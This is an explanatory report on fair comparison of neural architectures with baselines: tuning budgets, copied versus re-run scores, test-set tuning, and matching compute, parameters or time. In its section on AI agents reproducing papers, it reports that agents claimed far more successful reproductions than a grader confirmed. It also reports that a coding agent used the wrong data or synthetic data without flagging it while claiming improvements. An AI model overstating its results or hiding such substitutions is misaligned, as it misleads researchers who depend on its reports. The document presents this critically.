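# Comparing a new neural network architecture with baselines when tuning budgets and hyperparameter searches differ

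## What a reported score depends on

A neural network's architecture specifies which layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Researchers who propose a new architecture nearly always support it with a results table. Each row is a model, and each column is a benchmark, a public dataset with an agreed way of scoring. One row is the new model, and the others are baselines, existing models used for comparison. If the new model has the highest scores, the researchers usually conclude that its architecture is better.

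A results table can lead readers to the wrong conclusion about which architecture is better even when every number in it is right. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that a standard LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, beat newer designs once its settings were properly tuned. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and observed that much of the field's literature still calls a method "better" because it has more bold numbers.

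### A small comparison and its vocabulary

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, compared several newer sequence models, including Mamba, with an older one, the Transformer. A sequence model makes predictions from an ordered list of items, such as words or sensor readings. The Transformer has direct access to every earlier item in the list. Mamba, a state-space model, processes the items one by one and carries forward a compressed summary of fixed size, so it needs less computation for long sequences. They tested the models on associative recall, in which the input is a list of pairs, such as K 3, B 8, R 5, and the right answer when B appears again is 8.

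Before training either model, researchers must choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn from the data. Examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's weights), the number of layers and their width. One complete set of choices is a configuration. Researchers don't know the best configuration beforehand, so they search for it. They define a search space, the set of configurations that the search may try, and then run trials. In each trial, they train one configuration and score it on data held out for this purpose. The tuning budget is the amount of effort they allow for the search, measured in trials, compute or time.

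The training recipe is everything about training other than the architecture: the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights), its schedule, regularisation (measures against memorising the training data), data processing and the number of steps. Papers differ in which of these settings they fix as part of the recipe and which they tune in the hyperparameter search. For example, some fix the strength of regularisation and others tune it.

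Researchers train the network's weights on a training set, choose a configuration by its score on a validation set, and measure the final score on a test set. Walker, McLeod and colleagues (2024) followed a typical protocol in *Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations*. They pooled the official data of six time-series datasets and divided them again at random, 70:15:15. On one fixed split they ran a grid search, which tries every combination of the listed values, and kept the configuration with the highest validation accuracy. They then trained that configuration on five other random splits and reported the average test accuracy. Each training run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

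A separate test set is needed because the configuration that wins a search is partly lucky. A configuration's accuracy on a finite dataset differs from its accuracy on the whole population by an error that depends on which examples are in the dataset, and the highest of thirty scores tends to include an error in its favour. To measure this effect, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks and picked two winners from each pool of 30 trials, one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy inflated the score on every benchmark, but only mildly compared with the noise from data splits. Tuning all models on the test set barely changed their ranking. The comparison is unfair when only some of the models in a table were tuned on the test set. This can easily happen by accident,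 because several well-known implementations choose configurations and report scores on the same data, and some benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels.

### Five sources of a score

A score in a results table depends on the architecture, the training recipe, the hyperparameter search, the data split and chance. Authors want to draw conclusions about the architecture, but published cases give an idea of how much the other four can change the score.

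The hyperparameter search affected the reported score most in the recall experiment. The Transformer solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and close to perfect within a narrow range, which the coarser grid used by an earlier research group could miss. With the coarse grid, Mamba appeared unable to handle long sequences unless its width was about equal to their length, but Okpekpe and Orvieto used a finer grid and got it to solve the task at much smaller widths. Even with better tuning, Hyena, another newer model, lagged well behind the Transformer at low widths.

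The choice of depth and width can make a comparison misleading in the same way. On a related task, copying a string, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared models with 150 million parameters each. A 12-layer Transformer scored 100%. A 24-layer Mamba of the same width scored 16%, but a Mamba with 12 wider layers scored 100%. A researcher who matched the parameter counts by adding layers would have blamed the architecture for a low score caused by the choice of depth and width.

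In a more recent case, the search favoured the new model. In *LogSig-SSM*, Oury, Calvo Peiro and Tanaka (2026) proposed a model that condenses a long time series into a short sequence of summaries and passes these to a Mamba network. When they set the condensing step by a simple rule based on sequence length, average accuracy over six datasets was 64.0%. When they searched for that step's settings and kept the Mamba configuration the same, it was 71.7%. The search added 7.7 points, about twice the model's lead over the best baseline in the table (68.0%).

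Differences in recipe are harder to spot because papers often report them in an appendix. Raff and colleagues recall that authors in metric learning changed layers and optimizers when they introduced their proposed methods, which made the methods' effects look misleadingly large. Sometimes hardware forces the change. On one long dataset, Walker and colleagues had to cut the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, from 32 to 4 for Mamba and the other recurrent models, but they kept it at 32 for the models based on differential equations. The two groups of models therefore differ in recipe as well as architecture.

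A reported score depends on the data split, and two papers can use different data under the same dataset name. Walker and colleagues found 23 duplicated series in the public copy of EigenWorms, a benchmark of long recordings, and removed them. Anyone who left them in risked having one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, where a model could get the answer right by memorising.

Chance affects a score through both the seed and the search, since a random search may land on good values for one model and poor ones for another. On EigenWorms, Mamba's accuracy in the table of Walker and colleagues is 70.9, with a standard deviation of 15.8 over the five runs. The standard error of the average is therefore roughly 7 points (15.8 divided by the square root of 5). The next model up scores 75.0, only 4.1 points higher, so these figures don't show which of the two is better. The five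 runs used five different splits, so the spread mixes the effect of the split with that of the seed.

A difference between two rows can be attributed to the architecture only if the other four sources match, or if someone has shown that they do not matter for the comparison. Matching can mean tuning a setting separately for each model instead of giving both the same value. Google's tuning guide *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts hyperparameters into three kinds. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, which here means the architecture. Nuisance hyperparameters need separate tuning for each value of the scientific ones. The learning rate is the standard example, because its best value generally depends on the architecture. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, so the conclusion may not hold at other values. Giving both models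 the same learning rate turns a nuisance hyperparameter into a fixed one and favours whichever model that rate suits better.

Which architecture scores better can depend on whether researchers tune each one separately. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), a plain Transformer beat a hierarchical model by 0.199 nats (a unit of prediction error) when both used the same hyperparameters. When the researchers searched eight configurations of learning rate and warm-up length for each model, the hierarchical model won by 0.235 nats.

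### Three claims that look alike

"Our model outperforms the baseline" can mean at least three things, and authors switch between these meanings. Let s(A, c) be the test score of architecture A in configuration c, averaged over many splits and seeds under a stated recipe.

The narrowest claim a score comparison can support is that one trained model scores higher than another. This is often all that someone choosing a model to download needs to know. The claim concerns two particular sets of weights, so it doesn't matter how much tuning each model received. It is also relatively easy to test. Both models have to run on the same test set with the same metric, neither model's configuration should have been chosen using that set, and the set has to be large enough for the gap to exceed sampling error. With 1,000 independent test examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of one score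 is about 0.95 percentage points, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence of a real difference.

A stronger reading is that this architecture is better at a stated budget. Each architecture A gets n trials, and the search keeps the configuration c(n) with the highest validation score. The better architecture is the one with the higher s(A, c(n)) on average over repeated searches, since a search with other random draws would have found another configuration. Supporting this claim requires equal budgets, search spaces of comparable breadth, a common recipe and several seeds. The paper must also state the budget, because which architecture is better may depend on it. On associative recall, someone who can try only a few learning rates should prefer the Transformer, because nearly any sensible value works for it. This is an advantage of the Transformer, but it would be a mistake to report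 it as a limit on what Mamba can do.

The strongest claim is that the new architecture is better when each model is tuned as well as possible. This compares the highest values of s(A, c) over all configurations, which no finite search is sure to reach. As the number of trials n grows, s(A, c(n)) rises towards that maximum faster for some architectures than for others, so a lead at eight trials can shrink or reverse at two hundred. Experiments can make the claim plausible if the gap persists as the budget grows, more trials no longer improve either model, and the best hyperparameter values lie well inside the search space. Google treats a best point near the boundary as a sign that the search was probably too narrow.

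The eight-configuration search in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* is decent evidence for a claim about that tuning budget, but weaker evidence for the structural advantage the paper takes it to support. The hierarchical model did best at the highest learning rate in its grid, so the search had probably not reached the best rate for it. The search also covered only two hyperparameters, at a single training length of 10,000 steps. Whether the lead would survive a wider search for both models is still open.

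A proof can occasionally establish a difference between architectures that no amount of tuning can remove. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that mix attention layers with state-space layers. They proved that for any ordering of the layers, there is a task that this ordering can solve within given limits on memory and attention window, but that no other ordering of the same depth can solve within those limits. No ordering in this class of models is therefore best at every task, so any claim that one is superior has to name the task.

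### The usual awkward table

Few authors can train every baseline themselves under one protocol. More typically, a small group with a new sequence model, a few graphics cards and a deadline takes most of its baseline scores from three or four earlier papers. These are copied baselines, as opposed to re-run baselines, which the group trains and scores itself. The larger settings of the group's own model do not fit in memory, so its search covers only part of the space that earlier authors explored for the baselines. One baseline has no published result on one of the benchmarks, so its cell in the results table stays empty.

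Copied scores depend on other people's training recipes, hyperparameter searches and data splits. The memory limit narrows the new model's search, which probably puts it at a disadvantage. The extra attention given to the new model helps it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Because of the empty cell, one row's average covers fewer benchmarks than the rest.

Most of this appears in Oury and colleagues' main classification table, which covers sixteen models and six datasets. Six of its baseline rows exactly match rows Walker and colleagues published two years earlier. A Transformer ran out of memory on EigenWorms, another model has no result there, and three rows use a single seed. Oury and colleagues ran 200 trials per dataset for their own model, 100 of them on its Mamba part, whereas Walker and colleagues had tried all 1,458 configurations in a grid for Mamba.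 Oury and colleagues disclose all of this. The table still has value, but these details affect which of the three claims it can support.

This report first covers whether a published number can replace a fresh run, because that determines how much is left to match. It then covers how to match hyperparameter searches and what a result still supports if nobody matched them. Memory limits and empty table cells are discussed separately, as is variation between runs, which affects every row. The report then covers what happened when researchers reran published comparisons, followed by a step-by-step check of one real table and, finally, how much a comparison with unequal budgets can show.

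## Reusing a published baseline number or running the baseline again

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves a training run and often a whole hyperparameter search. The copied score is acceptable if running the baseline under the new paper's protocol would have given about the same number. This requires both papers to use the same data split, preprocessing, metric, inputs, rule for selecting a configuration, and number of runs behind the score. Researchers should run the baseline again if any of these differs or if they can't find out whether it does.

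Scores often pass from table to table, so researchers should first trace a number to the paper where it originally appeared, then read the latest version of that paper. *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues, 2023) reran six recommender systems that represent users and items as a graph. NGCF's developers had recalculated the published results for that system, the oldest of the six, because of errors in preparing one dataset and calculating one metric, so anyone who copies from the original conference paper gets the wrong numbers. It also helps to know why a score was published. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, came with baseline scores intended as examples, but other researchers reused them as benchmarks.

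### Six conditions for copying a score

Two papers that use the same data split should report the same number of training and test examples. Anelli and colleagues list 29,858 users, 40,981 items and 810,128 interactions in the training set of Gowalla, a social network dataset, so a paper with other counts used a different split or filter. Equal counts don't prove that each part contains the same examples, so using the original split files is safest. A reported score can also reveal a mismatch. On a test set of 200 examples, the accuracy of a single run is a multiple of 0.5 points, so it can't be 71.3, although an average over five runs can be, because it is a multiple of 0.1.

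Preprocessing is harder to compare because papers describe it briefly. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, studied GRU4Rec, a recommender that predicts which item a website visitor will view next. They removed immediate repeats of an item from each visit, a step missing from the original GRU4Rec papers. For one dataset, they also rebuilt the visits because some of those supplied mixed several users. Both steps change the test data as well as the training data. Researchers can detect such differences with little compute by scoring a method that needs no training. On Gowalla, for example, recommending the most popular items to everyone gives a recall of 0.0416 in Anelli and colleagues' setup. A group that gets a clearly different number has different data or a different metric.

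The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Recall at 20, for example, is the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. Anelli and colleagues calculated it by ranking every item the user had not interacted with in the training set. The GRU4Rec example in Microsoft's Recommenders collection ranks only 50 items, which makes a high score much easier to get. Papers sometimes also use different metrics for the same benchmark. The official metric for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, is the Matthews correlation, but Fregonara and colleagues used accuracy so that one metric would cover all their benchmarks. Such differences are faster to find in the evaluation code than in the paper.

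A model's inputs are the information it receives about each example. The original GRU4Rec takes only the item a visitor viewed, while Microsoft's version also takes the item's category. A reader is unlikely to notice this difference from the score, but can find it in the data-loading code and in the size of the model's first layer.

The selection rule determines which configuration and training checkpoint produced the reported score. Authors may keep the final weights or those that did best on held-out data, and they may report the score on the same data. Fregonara and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa, a language model whose implementation keeps the weights with the highest validation accuracy and reports the score on the same validation split. Warning signs of this overlap are a paper that mentions no separate validation set and a benchmark whose organisers withhold the test labels.

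Finally, a score may be one run, an average, or the best of several. A score with no stated spread usually comes from one run. BERT used several random restarts on the smaller tasks and kept the model that did best on the development set. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is enough to hide or create a typical lead.

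A score can meet all six conditions and still come from a weak hyperparameter search, because the conditions ensure only that both papers measured the same thing.

### Checking a copied score and marking it

Papers leave out enough detail that authors should re-run the baseline for at least one number copied from each source paper. Often they can do this without training. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) used a classifier to check what had been released with a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it could verify, 33% came with code, data and trained weights, 44% had code but no weights, and 13% had no code. When the weights are available, scoring them with the new paper's own code tests the split, preprocessing, metric and inputs within minutes or hours. Testing the selection rule or the number of runs requires retraining.

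Researchers re-running a baseline need to decide beforehand how closely its score must match the published one. Suppose the original paper reports a standard deviation s over k runs, and the researchers train the baseline n times. If their runs vary by a similar amount, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about s√(1/k + 1/n). With s = 1 point and five runs on each side, that is 0.63 points, so a tolerance of two standard errors is about 1.3 points. A score that is too high also fails the check, because the test split may be easier or test examples may have leaked into training.

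This calculation also shows that cells with a small spread are far better tests. Mamba's score on EigenWorms in Walker and colleagues' table has a standard deviation of 15.8 over five runs, so the tolerance would be about 20 points either way, and almost any working implementation would pass.

The results table should mark each score as copied or re-run and name the source of each copied one. Anelli and colleagues do this for a single cell, using an asterisk to mark a score for the method EASE that they took from another benchmark. Oury and colleagues disclose the copied rows of their time series table in the text, which is much better than not disclosing them, but many readers look only at the table.

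### When published scores held up and when they did not

Copying baseline scores made little difference for graph-based recommenders. The NGCF paper used only baselines trained for that paper, while the papers on five later models copied at least some scores from earlier work. Anelli and colleagues re-implemented all six models in one framework, using the best hyperparameters reported in the original papers, and compared the results on three datasets. The largest change was 0.0058, when DGCF's recall on the Gowalla dataset fell from 0.1794 to 0.1736. Most changes were around 0.001 or 0.002, but the scores are low enough that some of these are larger in relative terms. For example, NGCF's drop from 0.0337 to 0.0319 on a book dataset is about 5%. The order of the models by recall stayed the same on every dataset. By nDCG, a metric that gives more credit to relevant items near the top of the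 list, one pair changed places on Gowalla, where DGCF was 0.0003 ahead of GFCF in the published scores and 0.0041 behind it in the re-run.

Anelli and colleagues think the scores agreed because the papers shared some authors, and therefore settings and implementations, but they call this an assumption. They don't consider copying published scores safe in general. The work was also unusually easy because nearly all the papers used the same public split and most gave their final hyperparameters.

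A group that copies a whole table of baselines also copies its omissions, even if it copies the numbers accurately. Most of the graph papers had tested only one or two methods that don't use graph networks and had left out several strong ones. When Anelli and colleagues tuned one random-walk method, RP3beta, with 20 configurations, it came second on the Yelp 2018 dataset by nDCG, ahead of five of the six graph models.

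Hidasi and Czapp found much larger errors in re-implementations of GRU4Rec. The official version, in Hidasi's repository, runs on a discontinued software framework, so others have good reason to rewrite it. Hidasi and Czapp examined six rewritten versions and excluded Microsoft's because it was a different algorithm under the same name. They tuned the official version with 200 trials on each of five datasets and gave the rewritten versions the same settings where supported. To separate the effects of bugs from those of missing features, they repaired each version in stages and also ran the official code after turning off the features that version lacked.

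| Rewritten version | Loss in recall as downloaded | Loss after all repairs | Loss of official code with the same features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 79–91% | 37–62% | 30–42% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 43–94% | 32–49% | 32–44% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 6–36% | 1–21% | 1–14% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2–23% | no repairs beyond a typo | 2–14% |

The performance losses are relative to the full official version with the same cross-entropy loss function, and the ranges cover the five datasets. GRU4REC-pytorch applied one transformation twice, carried information from one visitor's session into another's, and ignored some settings for dropout, a form of regularisation. GRU4Rec_Tensorflow treated the probability of dropping a unit as the probability of keeping it. After repairs, most of the remaining performance loss came from missing features. GitHub stars were a poor guide to quality. GRU4REC-pytorch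 and GRU4Rec_Tensorflow each had over 200, while the less popular Torch-GRU4Rec came much closer to the original.

A separate hyperparameter search for each version might have recovered some of the loss. Even so, a researcher who downloaded GRU4REC-pytorch and used good published settings would have reported a baseline with at most a fifth of its real strength. Hidasi and Czapp suspect that faulty versions explain some of the inconsistent GRU4Rec scores in the literature.

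Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, re-implemented the seven entries to a 2019 competition on finding surgical instruments in images. They worked without any code, from the written descriptions that the organisers had required. The accuracy and robustness rankings both had a new winner. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.59 between the original and new accuracy rankings and 0.40 between the robustness rankings. The original robustness winner's score fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

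The descriptions were usually clear about the optimizer but vague about data augmentation (the random changes made to training images) and about how the team had chosen its final model. The vagueness about model choice mattered a great deal because the robustness score depended on the worst 5% of cases. A model that missed instruments in 5% of images could score zero, so teams had reason to choose one that rarely missed any. A re-implementer who chooses by lowest validation loss gets a different model. This was only one competition, and random variation in training may explain part of the change, but the descriptions were more detailed than those in most papers.

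These cases differ mostly in what the re-implementers had to work from and whether they checked their work against it. Anelli and colleagues had code, split files and final settings, and they compared every score with the published one. Reinke and colleagues had only a prose description. The people who rewrote GRU4Rec could have used the official code as a reference, and comparing their scores with its scores would have exposed most of the bugs.

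### Baselines tuned on the test set

A copied score may come from authors who chose their configuration on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues measured the resulting inflation as the test accuracy of the configuration picked by test accuracy minus that of the one picked by validation accuracy. This difference can't be negative. Their five benchmarks were MNIST-1D (a small artificial dataset), CIFAR-10 (images), and the text tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA. On each benchmark, they tested eight architectures with 30 runs each, and every run used a new data split and 30 new random configurations.

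| Benchmark | Average inflation per architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Architectures that rise if only they are test-tuned | Architectures that rise if all are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
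| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases. It can still matter because it always raises the score, while the noise between runs averages out.

When all models were test-tuned, rankings barely changed because every model gained a similar amount. The only changes were two swaps between neighbours whose validation-tuned scores differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, well within the noise. If architecture A leads B by d points under validation tuning, and test tuning raises their scores by a and b, A's lead becomes d + a − b. On RTE, ALBERT led BERT by 0.50 points, and test tuning raised their scores by 1.68 and 1.75, so ALBERT's lead shrank by only 0.07. If only BERT is test-tuned, the other models have no similar gain to offset its own. Its score rises from 67.85 to 69.60, and it overtakes both ALBERT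 (68.35) and XLNet (68.53). Across the five benchmarks, 18 of 40 architectures gained at least one rank when each was the only one test-tuned.

Large gaps between some models also helped keep the rankings unchanged. DistilBERT's score on RTE was inflated the most, by 2.81 points, but it was almost 6 points behind the next model. All the architectures also had the same number of trials and a purely random search. Fregonara and colleagues warn that searches that learn from earlier trials could inflate scores more, and unequal numbers of trials would probably inflate some models' scores more than others.

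If the copied baseline was tuned on the test set and the new model was not, the comparison is biased against the new model, so a lead still counts but a small deficit is inconclusive. If only the new model was tuned on the test set, a lead of a point or two on a small text dataset may come entirely from that tuning. Researchers who cannot re-run the baseline can report a second score for their own model, chosen on the test set from the same number of trials, and label both scores.

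### Re-implementing a baseline step by step

Anyone rerunning a baseline should start with a fixed version of the original authors' code and the original data files. Even then, they may not reproduce the published result. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt by Arvan, Pina and Parde to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data, which succeeded 25% of the time. One reason for such failures is that the code often differs from the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The system retrieved code for 87 papers and reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper. It found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the sample. Human experts reviewed 120 of the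 findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

The next step is to reproduce a published score with this unmodified code. Salunkhe and colleagues have a good method for setting the target. Before each attempt, they write down the configuration, the metric, the reported value, the data it covers and the score that counts as success. They choose the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. For one method of adapting image models, for instance, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. Setting the success score beforehand matters because researchers may be tempted to stop looking for bugs once a baseline score is low but believable.

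Only after this should the baseline move to the codebase that the new model uses. The port is necessary if the comparison is to share data loading and evaluation, and most of the GRU4Rec errors arose at this stage. Several tests would have caught them:

- Load the same weights into both versions, switch off all randomness and feed them the same batch. The outputs should agree up to rounding error.
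- Compare the loss and its gradients on that batch, which reveals a wrong formula or a transformation applied twice.
- Run several batches in a row. GRU4REC-pytorch's incorrect resets appear only when one visitor's session ends and another begins.
- Change each hyperparameter to an extreme value and confirm that something happens. A dropout setting that has no effect, or the opposite effect, shows up at once.
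- Take a few optimizer steps in both versions and compare the weights. The built-in Adagrad optimizers in PyTorch and TensorFlow lack the momentum option that the official GRU4Rec uses.

Then train the ported version with the original recipe and check its score against the same target.

Without code, these comparisons are impossible, but papers usually give intermediate quantities such as the parameter count or a simpler variant's result. In Salunkhe and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, the successful runs that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much compute on it. Skipping this check was the most common error and occurred in 63 of 400 runs.

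The training recipe should change last. If someone ports the code and changes the optimizer at the same time, either change could cause a lower score, and there is no longer a published number to compare it with.

### When the published score does not reproduce

A failed reproduction is weak evidence against the original paper. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, an agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target, and they could not tell how many misses came from agent error and how many from seeds and hardware. At a large reproduction event run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in the summer of 2026, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later disproved some claimed refutations. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, also reports that several authors confirmed problems when contacted and began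 corrections, so writing to the original authors is worth the delay.

If the gap remains, the paper should report both the published and re-run scores, along with the code version, number of seeds, tolerance, settings tried and any reply from the baseline's authors. The new model's claimed lead should hold against the higher score, provided that score meets the six conditions. If the paper reports only the lower score, its authors' failure to reproduce the baseline makes their own model look better. A fuller account of the failure can go to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event that is an official NeurIPS track this year.

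### Newer training methods for older baselines

A baseline number published in 2017 reflects the training recipe used at the time. If the new model uses a better optimizer, a longer schedule or stronger data augmentation, the baseline should be retrained with these too, and its hyperparameters tuned again. Otherwise the difference in results may come from the training recipe as much as from the architecture. Tuning alone can have a large effect. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Brigato and colleagues in which a standard baseline beat several specialised methods after tuning just the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

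The objection to updating baselines is that the new model is then compared with a baseline that nobody has published, and that the update might be done badly, since a new recipe can suit one architecture and harm another. The best answer is to train both architectures under both recipes, which gives four scores. The old architecture with the old recipe should match the published score, which confirms that the implementation works. Comparing it with the other three shows how much of the improvement comes from the recipe, how much comes from the architecture, and whether the new architecture needs the new recipe. If there is only enough compute for two of the four, both models should use the same recipe, normally the newer one, and the published score can stay in the table as a reference, marked as copied.

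A baseline should also include improvements that its own authors published later. GRU4Rec appeared in 2015 and got better loss functions in 2017, but two of the popular reimplementations offer little more than the 2015 features. A paper that uses one of them as "GRU4Rec" is comparing its new model with a version that GRU4Rec's authors replaced years ago.

### What AI agents can now reproduce

Authors often say that re-running baselines would take too long or cost too much. AI agents that write and run code have weakened this argument, but how much depends on what the original authors released.

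Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether four AI agents could reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, giving each agent one attempt per paper. Each agent received the paper, everything its authors had released and a budget of GPU time. Another AI model graded the attempts from logs and outputs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those that lacked weights and 15% of those that lacked code. Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, in what Salunkhe and colleagues describe as a sustained effort, though the two studies used different standards of success.

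More compute would not have helped much, since the failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed.

Other tests, with easier tasks, give higher figures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun released code, but CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results people had already reproduced. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent turn each claim into a target with recorded evidence. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs over four papers, although the numerical accuracy varied between runs. At the Hugging Face event, participants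 with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Abid reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced.

A coding agent can also produce a plausible number from the wrong experiment. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked Claude Code to reproduce the baseline from each of 11 papers and then improve on it. The agent reported an improvement in all 11 cases, each within a working day. Suwannik did not audit the code or run it independently, so the 11 reported improvements don't show how often the agent reproduced a baseline correctly. In some cases the agent had used the wrong dataset file or synthetic data without flagging it, and a person had to catch the error. In another, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent compared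 results from its own substitute with the published ones, which doesn't meet the conditions for copying a score.

A scaled-down reproduction can show that an effect is real, but it can't supply a score for a results table. For example, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate a figure from a paper, and asked for a faithful smaller version when the full experiment did not fit those limits.

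These success rates probably understate what agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. The September 2026 survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that almost all the published results it covers come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

An attempt in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost $12.21 on average, mostly for GPU time, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66 including the failures. At that rate, six baselines would cost about $400. However, the average combines papers with very different costs. Among those with the largest compute budget, 96 hours on an H100 GPU, only one of 48 attempts succeeded. The estimate also excludes any hyperparameter search beyond the published settings and the time a person needs to check the agent's work. For a small baseline with released code, lack of time is no longer a good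 reason to skip a single-cell check. Cost remains as strong a reason as before to reuse the published number when a baseline takes thousands of GPU-hours to train.

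## Setting matched budgets and searches

When researchers run a baseline themselves, they decide how much training and tuning it gets. They usually aim to give both models equal resources, which can mean equal numbers of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) or equal amounts of training data, computation, time or tuning effort. Two architectures rarely match on all of these at once, so researchers have to choose which one to match based on what they want to claim.

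### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Claim it supports | Models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Better score for a given model size | Those that do more computation with each weight |
| Training data | More learned from the same examples | Those with expensive training steps |
| Arithmetic operations | Better score for the same computation | Those whose operations run slowly on current hardware |
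| Wall-clock time | Better score after the same time on the stated hardware | Those with well-optimised code |
| Tuning effort | Better score after the same search | Those with few sensitive hyperparameters or well-known good settings |

Matching parameter counts works for claims about model size, which matters when a model has to fit on a phone, but the amount of computation can still differ. For example, looped Transformers run some of their layers more than once. In a case from *SMELT* (2026), a 12-layer network runs its middle 6 layers twice, so it does the work of 18 layers with the parameters of 12. This is about 50% more computation per token (a word or part of a word). Making the network narrower or shallower removes this advantage, but also reduces the parameters and the memory available for earlier tokens. *SMELT* adjusts for computation, parameters and memory, and lists the mismatches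 that remain.

Comparing models trained on equal amounts of data suits problems where data is scarce, such as medical recordings. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), two language models of equal size trained on 20 billion tokens, but one used 1.83 times as much computation as the other. When the researchers trained the model that had used less computation on more tokens until the computation matched, it reached a lower loss than the other model (2.760 against 2.797). A larger pair of models ranked the same way, but each result comes from one seed.

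Researchers usually count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The count doesn't depend on the hardware or the quality of the code, but it predicts running time poorly. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) confirmed that convolutional layers with equal FLOPs can differ in running time. In *Bolmo* (2025), a study of language models that read bytes, FLOPs explained only about 63–66% of the variation in speed. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) describes new designs that ran several times slower than a standard network at nearly equal FLOPs, because their code lacked optimised low-level routines.

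Matching FLOPs therefore suits claims about an architecture's potential, while matching time suits advice about what to use now. Timings also depend on input length. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax attention, the standard Transformer mechanism, with linear-attention models, which have a fixed-size memory. With inputs of 4,000 tokens, softmax attention trained at 82% of the speed of the fastest linear model, Gated DeltaNet. At 32,000 tokens, each of its training steps took 3.5 times as long.

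Researchers also need to state what their budget measures. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, points out that models that use the same amount of computation to run may still differ in the amount used to train them. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), the ranking of methods depended on whether the budget counted updates, candidate evaluations or elapsed time. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that researchers who report only one efficiency measure can unknowingly make their own model look better than it is, so it is best to report several.

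Models with the same time limit per run can still receive different amounts of tuning. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) kept the original limit of 12 hours per run but added a small hyperparameter search for each dataset. The tuned model beat both published baselines of its type on 15 of 17 tasks, even though it received less of each simulation's history as input.

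The gain from an architecture can also vary with scale. *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for testing language-model architectures, therefore compares them at several compute budgets. Total training compute is C = M × D, where M is the FLOPs per token and D is the number of tokens, so the same budget allows a large model trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many. The most thorough version searches over this trade-off and also tunes the learning rate and batch size, for example on a 4 × 4 grid. The version that uses the least compute trains one model per budget with the baseline's settings, which favours the baseline, especially when the new architecture is very different from it.

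### A benchmark in which the winner changes with the budget

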